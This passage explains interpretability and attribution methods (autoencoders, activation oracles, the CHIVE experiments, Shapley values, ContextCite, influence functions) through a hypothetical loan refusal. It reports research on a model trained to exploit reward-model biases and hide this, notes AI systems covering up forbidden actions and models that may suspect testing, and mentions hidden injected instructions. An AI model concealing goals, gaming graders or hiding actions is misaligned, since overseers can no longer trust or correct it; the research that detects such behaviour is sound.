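Because a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer, researchers also look for reasons in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. The probes for false claims described earlier reduce these numbers to a single score. Other tools return a list of concepts, a diagram or a paragraph of English. These tools appeal to Ms Novak's lender because activations, unlike a self-explanation, are part of the computation that produced "refuse". But a description of an activation can be wrong, and it may not help anyone predict what the model will do.

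### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

An activation can contain thousands of numbers, and a single one of them usually has no meaning that a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the activation $\mathbf{h}$ as a sum of a few parts:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed pattern, called a feature, that the autoencoder learned in training. The coefficient $f_i$ is the feature's strength in this activation, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training brings the sum close to $\mathbf{h}$ while keeping almost all of the $f_i$ at zero. An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software that uses a language model to write and test the labels.

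The reader gets a list of labels for each token. At the word "late" in Ms Novak's file, the list might include "missed payments" and "credit cards". A concept can appear only if the autoencoder has a feature for it, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that it is hard to predict which concepts will be missing. The autoencoder may also be less necessary than most researchers have thought. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that the company Goodfire argues that single neurons are already fairly readable.

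An attribution graph uses such features to trace one particular answer. For each feature, researchers estimate how much a small change in its strength would change the model's score $s$ for the answer. The simplest estimate is

$$a_i = f_i\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial f_i}.$$

The graph then links the most influential features in a path from the prompt to the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to investigate an odd result from Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature was already active while the model read the question, and it influenced the answer more than an "ends in 92" feature at the tool's output did. Apparently the model had solved the problem itself and relied on its own result.

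Of the four tools, only the attribution graph produces output that directly describes causes, but it is hard to use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, acknowledges that trained researchers have to interpret both these graphs and the output of sparse autoencoders.

### Describing activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. *LatentQA* describes the underlying method. Researchers collect a model's activations from conversations they already know something about, for instance because they told the model at the start to talk about quantum paradoxes. They then train a second model to answer questions about what they know, using the activations as input.

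A loan officer could ask an oracle whether the late payment mattered. But the question suggests an answer, and the oracle may give a plausible one instead of reading it from the activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up reason about how memorable a brand name was. These oracles were trained on narrow data, so a good oracle may do better.

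A natural-language autoencoder works without a question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. If the second copy can rebuild the activation well, the text presumably contains much of the information in it. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction, Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

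This formula does not reward text for being true or readable. The text is readable because the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the prompt remained common throughout training. In one case, the text attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that did not contain it. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers could check only claims about the prompt, not claims about the model's reasoning.

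Some of the descriptions correspond to something that affects the output. Given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 produced activations that the autoencoder described as a plan to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in this description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The rhyme then changed as intended about half the time.

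### The CHIVE experiments

A convincing description of a model's internal activity is weak evidence that the tool that produced it works. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random parameters. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions.

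*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual simulatability to test how well three of the tools help to predict a model's behaviour on a changed prompt. Most earlier tests of this kind planted a cue, so the researchers knew the cause in advance. The paper's system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), instead looks for unexpected behaviour on ordinary prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations.

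In one of these conversations, a user asks Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than the first parameter, then adds the second parameter. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30.

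Further edits tested other explanations for the mistake. Gemma still made it about 93% of the time when shown the function on its own, so the surrounding code was not the cause. A comment explaining what the parameters do reduced the error rate only to 73%. With the parameters named "upper" and "lower", the rate was 57%. Gemma usually worked through the arithmetic correctly but then stated the range that the names suggested.

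Claude Opus 4.6 runs these investigations. It reads 30 responses to a prompt, flags anything unexpected, and tries roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, with 30 new responses to each edited version. Another model answers the same yes-or-no question about every response, which gives the rate of "yes" answers for each version of the prompt.

Each investigation supplies up to four claims that a certain edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, as renaming the parameters did (83 points), and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The gap between the thresholds is useful because, with 30 responses per version, chance alone can easily move a rate near 50% by 15 points. The labels come only from the measured rates, so they do not depend on whether Opus explained the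 behaviour correctly.

The false claims are not easy to spot, because each is an edit that Opus proposed trying. Filters then removed behaviours with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not recur, leaving 1,294 claims about Gemma.

The predictor is a language model that reads the conversation and one claim, and gives the probability that the claim is true. It first uses the transcript alone, then adds one of the tools, which it may use up to five times. It can question an activation oracle, or it can choose up to 32 tokens per call and see either a natural-language autoencoder's text or a sparse autoencoder's 15 most active features for each token. It may not edit the prompt, since that would amount to running the experiment whose result it has to predict.

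The table shows the AUROC for claims about Gemma (0.5 is chance).

| Predictor | Transcript alone | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's predictions over the transcript alone, and two made them much worse. More tool calls did not help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning. This disappointing result does not come from sceptics, since Karvonen led the work that introduced activation oracles and three co-authors helped develop natural-language autoencoders.

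### Why the tools did not help

The tools did affect the predictor's estimates, in one case for the worse. Gemma had to look up the goals that people set on Twitch, a streaming site, but the user named no channel. Gemma chose "xqc", a famous streamer's channel, copying the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool. Changing that setting stopped the behaviour. Without help, the predictor gave this change a 56% chance of having an effect. When given the autoencoder's text at the tokens for that name, which was about famous streamers, it wrongly lowered its estimate to 32%.

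The same tool helped in another case, in which Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot although MiniLM cannot generate text. The edit added a requirement that the chatbot reply in natural language. The autoencoder's output contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that cannot, so the predictor lowered its estimated chance of an effect from 50% to 25%. The lower estimate was more accurate, because the edit had no effect.

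With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would do nothing. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour, and these gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the tools' output, which usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour but almost never said that one caused the other. They found an explicit causal statement in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only three (0.6%) of the 479 claims in which the edit had changed the behaviour. The figure was 1.2% when they searched its output for every token, not just those the predictor had chosen.

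Vaguer clues were common but added little. They appeared for 47% of the edits that mattered and for 30% of those that did not, and most repeated what the predictor could already infer from the transcript. Adding them to its estimate raised the AUROC by 0.001. (A language model did the counting, and Karvonen and colleagues treat these figures as a rough diagnosis.)

Ms Novak's lender would face the same problem. The text for the late payment might mention missed payments, and the text for the recommendation might mention risk and refusal, even if deleting the late payment would not change the recommendation. The lender would learn that the model had registered the late payment, but not whether it had affected the recommendation.

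It is unclear whether better tools could fix this. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would have to examine the model's parameters or the connections between its parts. Or the information may be there, but the tools may fail to extract it. CHIVE did not test attribution graphs, which are designed to estimate causal effects. It also did not test recent tools for reading activations, such as the one in Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, which lists the concepts a model represents at its intermediate stages.

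### Audits of models with implanted behaviours

Similar tools have done better in audits of models that researchers deliberately trained to behave in a particular way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that grade language models during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. Another language model, acting as the auditor, had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour.

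According to Anthropic, auditors with a natural-language autoencoder found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even if they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it, and then found a phrase such as "known reward model biases" in the autoencoder's description of the model's activations. The autoencoder improved the success rate, but at least 85% of the audits that used it without the training data still failed.

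Sparse autoencoders did not help in these audits. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the biases. An earlier study of the same model found sparse autoencoders useful, but only when they were trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the invented study.

Karvonen and colleagues think implanted behaviour is easier to find because it leaves unusual content in the activations. If a model has been trained to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active but absent from the prompt. In the randomNum example, no such concept stands out. The prompt contains the words "max" and "min", so an auditor would expect them to be active.

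An audit tests whether a tool can reveal something that training put into a model and that the prompt does not mention. Researchers know the right answer because they implanted it, but their narrow training may leave clearer traces than a natural cause would. CHIVE instead tests whether a tool can identify which part of an ordinary prompt matters. It is the better guide if Ms Novak's refusal depends on something in her file or in the lender's instructions. The audits are more relevant if someone suspects that a vendor trained its model to disfavour certain applicants.

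Supporters of these tools could reply that they are meant to suggest causes, which researchers then check by other means. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the autoencoder's text showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

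Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four such discoveries. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses. For every behaviour, the correct cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least 60% of attempts. For the replies in Russian, Claude Opus 4.1 achieved this in all ten attempts and Opus 4.5 in six of ten. So asking a language model for ideas may be nearly as good as reading the activations, and it is much cheaper. But the test covered only four cases, and people who already knew the answers wrote the descriptions.

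CHIVE is limited to behaviours whose causes can be checked by editing the prompt, and these are the behaviours for which a reading tool is least necessary. Anthropic uses such tools for questions that an edit cannot easily settle, such as whether a model suspected that it was being tested but did not write this down. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for these harder uses, but not as direct evidence about them. They also do not know how high a perfect predictor could score, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

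### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to create training data. After one of its own responses, a model reads a claim about how an edit would change that response and answers yes or no. In the example above, it would say whether it would describe the range of randomNum differently if the parameters were called a and b. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Opus had investigated Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3.5-397B had investigated itself.

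Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits that were not in their training data, including edits to prompts from a different source. Their AUROCs came within 0.03 of that of Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript. The improvement also carried over to planted cues, which the training had not targeted. Improvement generalized less broadly in earlier work by Hase and Potts, where a large gain on planted cues shrank to two points on ordinary questions.

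The models were still unreliable in places. One test used stories in which the user states an opinion about who was in the wrong, and the model had to say whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. After training, it correctly answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and wrongly answered yes in 9% of the others. Qwen3.5-397B recognised none of the cases where the opinion had mattered before training, and only 11% afterwards. If a branch manager's opinion had affected the larger model's verdict on a loan, a lender that asked the model about it would therefore usually be told that it had not.

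Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict both their own behaviour and each other's, using the same data. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as that model predicted its own, so the training did not seem to give either model special insight into itself. This is some support for Sarkar's view that a model has no inside knowledge of how it reached an answer, but the evidence is mixed. Two earlier studies, including the work by Binder and colleagues mentioned above, found that models had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour in other settings.

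If another model can learn to predict the effects of edits just as well, a supervisor could train an open-weight model to predict how edits affect a commercial one, using only prompts and answers. The data for Qwen3-8B cost about $26,000 in Opus fees. For a single applicant, though, making the edit and checking the result is cheaper and more accurate.

Because a yes or no explains little, the researchers also trained models to explain their behaviour in free text. The training helped the large model somewhat with planted cues but did not help the small one. Other models then used the explanations to predict the effects of edits. Weak predictors improved, but strong ones did worse than with the transcript alone because the explanations contained confident, specific statements that were often wrong, which could also mislead a careful loan officer.

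### Interpretability work at Barclays and Anthropic

Banks are also interested in these methods. In *Beyond the black box*, a technical paper published by Risk.net, Tatsat and Shater (2026) present mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, as a way to identify and locate changes in those computations in language models used in finance. In the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) introduce Shater and Tatsat as Barclays quants (specialists in mathematical finance) who have a method for monitoring AI with such techniques.

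Monitoring a model is a more modest goal than explaining a refusal to a customer, because a monitoring tool doesn't need to identify the cause of any particular decision. If the model's internal computations on a fixed set of loan files changed noticeably after an update, the bank would know that it should repeat its other tests, even if nobody could say what the change meant.

The field's leading research groups have also changed their goals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once described the goal as the equivalent of an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team historically aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has turned to work likely to affect AI safety now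 or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on identifying which contextual factors drove a model's decision. CHIVE tested something very close to this, so the need for these tools is clearer than the evidence that they can meet it.

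With a shift to shorter-term work, a full explanation of a single decision is further off, at least from these two companies. Users may sooner get monitoring by the developer, which protects them but does not explain the model's decisions to them.

### Possible uses for applicants and supervisors

A deployer that rents a model normally cannot read its activations without the vendor's help. A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may be able to use one of the natural-language autoencoders that researchers have released for several such models. Reading a whole loan file this way would take a lot of computation, because the autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens per activation, a file of 3,000 tokens would produce 900,000 tokens of description, much of it repetitive and some of it false.

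The lender can answer most questions about a refusal without reading the model's internal activity. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone who can send prompts to a model can edit them and measure the result. Suppose the model recommends refusing Ms Novak in 24 of 30 runs. Without the late payment, it still recommends refusal in 22 of 30. When the lender replaces her one-year average income with the two-year average, refusals fall to 3 of 30. These 90 runs would show that the income figure drove the recommendation and the late payment hardly mattered. The lender could explain this to her in one sentence, and would also have found its own mistake in the income figure.

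Someone has to think of the right edit to test, and the model's reasoning may suggest the wrong one. CHIVE found that Qwen3-8B, asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a story, always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its reasoning cited the show's popularity, but the show was also first on the list. When it was moved to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A lender might therefore test whether the order of the documents in a file affects the model's recommendation, an effect few loan officers would suspect.

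Detecting small effects takes many more runs. If the model refuses about half the time and an applicant's surname changes that rate by ten percentage points, the lender would need nearly 400 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for an audit of the system, but probably not for every complaint.

A description of the model's activations would be of little use to Ms Novak. She could not check it, and if it mentioned late payments, she might wrongly conclude that hers were the reason she was refused the loan. The lender would also take a risk by presenting the description as the principles it "actually applied", the standard that the Court of Justice set in CK's case. It would be safer for the lender to treat the description as a hypothesis, test it with an edit, and tell her the result.

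A supervisor could use such tools to find leads. Natural-language autoencoders can reveal traits that a model infers about a person from context, such as gender or occupation. If their descriptions of a model's internal activity on loan files repeatedly mentioned an applicant's probable ethnicity, which no form had asked for, a supervisor would have good reason to investigate. This would not yet be evidence of discrimination, because a model can represent a trait without using it.

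The next step would normally be to change the clues in the file, but that is difficult when they are spread over the applicant's name, address, employer and way of writing. A supervisor with access to the parameters could try to change the model's internal representation instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for an odd number, but the system's instructions said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description and added the resulting difference to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often. None of this work involved loan files, so a supervisor would first have to show that the technique works on them.

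Technical tests under Article 77 of the AI Act could in principle cover a model's internals. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. So if a vendor offers a description of activations as evidence that its model ignores ethnicity, the supervisor should ask how often the tool that produced it has detected an influence that tests on the prompt had already confirmed.

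## Tracing an answer to the prompt, the documents and the training data

Ms Novak's lender can test a suspected cause by editing her file and running the model again. But the file holds many facts whose effects can overlap, so the lender may also want to know how much each one contributed to the answer. A passage fetched by the retrieval system or a text in the training data may also have influenced the answer. Attribution methods try to estimate how much each of these contributed.

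### Dividing a risk score among the facts in a file

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In a credit decision, the players are the facts about the applicant, and the winnings are the amount by which those facts move the model's score. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ facts, and let $v(S)$ be the score when the model has only the facts in $S$. The Shapley value of fact $i$ is

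$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the change in the score from adding fact $i$ to the facts in $S$. The fraction weights each change so that the sum is an average over every order in which the facts could be added.

Suppose an applicant has high debts and a record of late payments, and a model gives these risk scores:

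| Facts the model has | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Debts only | 0.50 |
| Late payments only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.80 |

If the debts are added first, they raise the score by 0.30, from 0.20 to 0.50. If they are added second, they raise it by 0.50, from 0.30 to 0.80. Their Shapley value is the average of the two increases, 0.40. The late payments add 0.10 when they are added first and 0.30 when they are added second, so their Shapley value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.60, the full increase from 0.20 to 0.80.

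Deleting one fact at a time from the complete file would credit the debts with 0.50 and the late payments with 0.30. These add up to 0.80, which is more than the two facts contributed together, because each figure includes the full 0.20 by which they reinforce each other. The Shapley value splits this 0.20 equally between them.

The equal split is a convention, and it can mislead an applicant who wants to know what to change. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a score above 0.35. Subtracting the 0.40 attributed to the debts from the applicant's score of 0.80 leaves 0.40, which suggests that the lender would refuse the applicant even without the debts. The model would actually score the applicant at 0.30 without them, so the lender would approve the loan. To find out what would change the outcome, the lender has to rerun the model.

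Attribution is also harder when documents repeat the same information. Suppose the same debts appear in the credit report and in the bank statements, and either document alone raises the score from 0.20 to 0.50. Deleting only one leaves the score at 0.50, so one-at-a-time deletion gives each document zero credit. The Shapley value gives each 0.15, which is more sensible, but someone who sees two entries of 0.15 may think the debts matter half as much as they do.

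To calculate Shapley values, software also has to represent facts withheld from the model. It usually replaces them with values from other cases, called the background. This may combine one applicant's income of €1,500 a month with another's mortgage payment of €3,000, so the Shapley values depend partly on the model's scores for applicants who are very unlikely to exist.

### Shapley values and self-explanations in financial classification

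With 20 facts there are more than a million subsets, so software samples a few orders instead of trying them all. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, did this for four open models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models predicted whether Polish companies would go bankrupt, whether borrowers would repay their loans, and whether finance professionals in Hong Kong would fail to renew their licences. Each prompt listed the facts of one case and asked for a probability. The researchers used four random orders and five background cases, so a loan with 21 facts took about

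$$4\times(21+1)\times 5=440$$

model calls. They explained 250 cases per task, which came to about 1.32 million calls for the whole study.

AlMarri and colleagues also asked each model whether each fact would have a positive, neutral or negative impact, and compared the replies with the direction of the facts' Shapley values. Random guessing would agree 33% of the time. Gemma-2-9B did best, agreeing 50% of the time on average, or 57% when the prompt also asked for a short explanation. Qwen-2.5-7B did worst, with 25%, or 29% with the explanation. The researchers suspect that the models rely on the facts' names, so that they treat a word like "profit" as favourable whatever its role in the prediction.

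These results are a good reason not to rely on such a model's description of how it uses financial data, but they are limited. The models assessed each fact in general, without seeing a case, so they were not explaining any single decision. The question was also ambiguous, because a fact could have a "positive impact" on a classification task just by making the prediction more accurate. The loan comparison covered only 12 numeric facts, so a single fact changes the rate by about eight percentage points. The models also predicted loan repayment poorly, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67, which few lenders would accept.

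The Shapley values also differed from those of LightGBM, a conventional machine-learning model trained on the same kind of table. On average, the language models agreed with it about the direction of a fact's effect for only 55% to 60% of the facts. A lender that replaces its old credit model with a language model therefore cannot keep using the old model's explanations. (Asking a language model to put another model's Shapley values into words is a separate task.)

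### Removing sentences from the prompt

Loan files also contain letters and notes, which are not organized in columns. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) treats each sentence in the supplied text as a possible source and measures how removing some of the sentences affects the model's answer.

Their software takes a statement that the model has already written. It then removes a random half or so of the sentences from the prompt and computes how probable the same statement would now be. After repeating this with other random selections, it fits the formula

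$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the statement and $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was present and 0 if it was not. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's attribution score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter for any one statement. That assumption usually held, and it keeps the method cheap. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the researchers needed only 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences. Even a rough Shapley estimate with four random orders would need about 400.

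The ContextCite paper tested its scores on Wikipedia articles and news stories with two small models. One test removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's probability fell. The other measured how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat all the alternatives, including one-at-a-time deletion and a method that uses the model's attention weights (numbers that govern how strongly it draws on each earlier token). These results are strong evidence that the scores predict the effects of removal, at least for texts of this kind.

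Random removal handles repeated information better than deleting one sentence at a time. If Ms Novak's income appears in three sentences, all three will be missing in about one run in eight, or four of 32. The fall in the answer's probability in those runs is evidence that her income influenced it, though the software will attribute only part of the effect to each sentence.

The twelve-month income and the debts would probably score highly for the 44% figure in Ms Novak's summary. The policy sentence that requires a two-year average might score close to zero, since the model would have written 44% without it. A loan officer who knows the policy could learn more from that low score than from the high ones.

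ContextCite can also expose attempts to manipulate a model. When the researchers hid instructions in a text to change the model's answer, the method ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A lender could use it to check applicants' documents for such instructions.

### Citations the model did not use

Many assistants cite sources as they write. A citation supports a claim if the source contains evidence for it, but the model may not have used that source to produce the claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues would test whether it did by removing the source and checking whether the answer changes. For example, a model that learned the legal savings limit in training can state the limit and cite a regulation in the prompt that contains it. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the regulation. A model can also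 use a source that doesn't support its claim, as when it misreads a table.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a question and five passages and asked it to cite one passage per sentence. The model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon passage, although the Ledger article was still there.

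Between 9% and 15% of the citations moved in this way on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but only 3% did on a fourth set, with passages from the web. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better. A citation that moves shows that the model chose it by matching words, though the model might still have used the first passage to work out the answer. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, since four words may not change the citation when a model answers from memory and then picks the best-matching passage.

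A simpler way to trace an answer would be to ask the model which sources it relied on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this with eleven frontier models in *Did the Model Use That?*. They included a user's suggested answer in each question and asked the model to end its reply by naming any information it had relied on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was present, but at most once in four runs without it. Nine of the models named only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71% of them, but also 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Averaging each model's accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions gives scores between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50.

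Zhou and colleagues trained four smaller open models to disclose these influences. They reran the models without the suggestion or document, rewrote the last line of each reply to state whether the omitted material had affected the answer, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Training it to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning instead left its final answers at 0.50, which would not have helped the user. The improvement was smaller when two sources conflicted, and it barely extended to notes in the system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions and is where many lenders would put their policy. The questions also had short factual answers, unlike most questions about a loan file.

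### How often cited sources support the answer

*When fluency outpaces provenance* gives three criteria for a health citation: the source must exist, support the specific claim, and be adequate for the user's situation. Audits have concentrated on the first two.

Commercial models and research assistants still invent sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents (2026)* reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cite are fabricated. Software can catch many of these by trying to open each address, so this is the easiest failure to fix.

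It is harder to check whether a cited source supports a statement. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool called SourceCheckup and applies it to 800 common medical questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and some sources contradicted the response. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. The rates for whole responses are higher because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a response. Patients may still prefer this stricter measure, since they could act on a single unsupported statement, such as a dose.

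*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited search engines that write answers and "deep research" assistants that write long reports. It split each answer into statements and recorded which sources each statement cited and which sources supported it. Comparing the two revealed wrong citations and statements that no listed source supported. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. In deep research mode, 74.6% of YouChat's statements and 97.5% of Perplexity's had no support in the listed sources.

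An earlier benchmark reported much higher citation accuracy, from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The questions, systems and scoring differ, so the results are hard to reconcile. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had GPT-5 judge about 80,000 pairs, but its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human verdicts on 100 pairs that people also checked. The count excludes about 15% of the web pages because the software failed to read them. The figure for Perplexity is so extreme that it may partly reflect measurement error.

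Language models can be bad at checking citations because they sometimes report words that are not on the cited page. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) replaced correct page numbers in legal citations with wrong ones and asked GPT-5 whether the cited page supported the point. For about two-thirds of the wrong citations it accepted, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" words that were not there. A law firm could guard against this by requiring the model to quote the page exactly and using ordinary software to search the page for the quotation.

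Some answers have missing citations instead of wrong ones. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Some claims in the answers matched pages that the assistant had retrieved but not cited, so a user who opened every link would still not find where those claims came from. An audit of mental health questions, *Sources of Truth (2026)*, compared consumer products with the interfaces that companies use to build their own services. Answers had no citation in 7.3% of cases from the products and 19.8% from the interfaces. A clinic that builds its own chatbot should therefore not assume that it will cite sources as often as the product its staff tried at home. (Whether people read the cited documents, and what they do with them, is a question for experiments.)

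### Influence functions

A model may also draw on its training data, for example if it learned there that caterers often default. The most direct test would be to remove a training text, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can afford to do this for each of billions of texts, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function. For a training text $z$ and an answer $z'$, it is

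$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*,z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*,z).$$

The trained parameters are $\theta^*$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives a text a high probability. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ measures how the loss changes with small changes in the parameters. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves, and so how far the parameters would shift if the training text $z$ were removed. A positive value means that $z$ made the answer more likely. Dividing this value by the number of training texts estimates how much the answer's loss would rise if $z$ were removed.

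The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers of large models rarely train for that long. $H$ is also too large to invert, so all practical versions approximate it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution (2026)* describes two ways to test the resulting scores: retraining the model on random subsets of the data to see whether the scores predict the outcome, and checking whether they rank known supporting examples first. Studies cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting (2026)* found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting data.

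Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, combined retraining with a search for known examples. They trained small models on text such as Wikipedia, once in full and once without the sentences that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. If the first model identified Warsaw as Poland's capital and the second did not, the removed sentences must have mattered. Only 261 facts in the Wikipedia experiment passed this check. The researchers then examined the ten sentences that each influence method ranked highest for such a fact. At best, 26% of these sentences linked the two names in the Wikipedia experiment, and 35% did in an experiment with another text collection.

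Most of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the fact. With one of the better methods, 66% of the top ten contained only one of the two names, for instance Paris without France. Such sentences may have helped the model answer, because a model that has often seen "Paris" is more likely to produce it. But a user who asks where the model learned a fact and receives "Buenos Aires, October 23" cannot use it to check the fact. The methods did better on some points of grammar, where up to 86% of the top ten contained the right construction.

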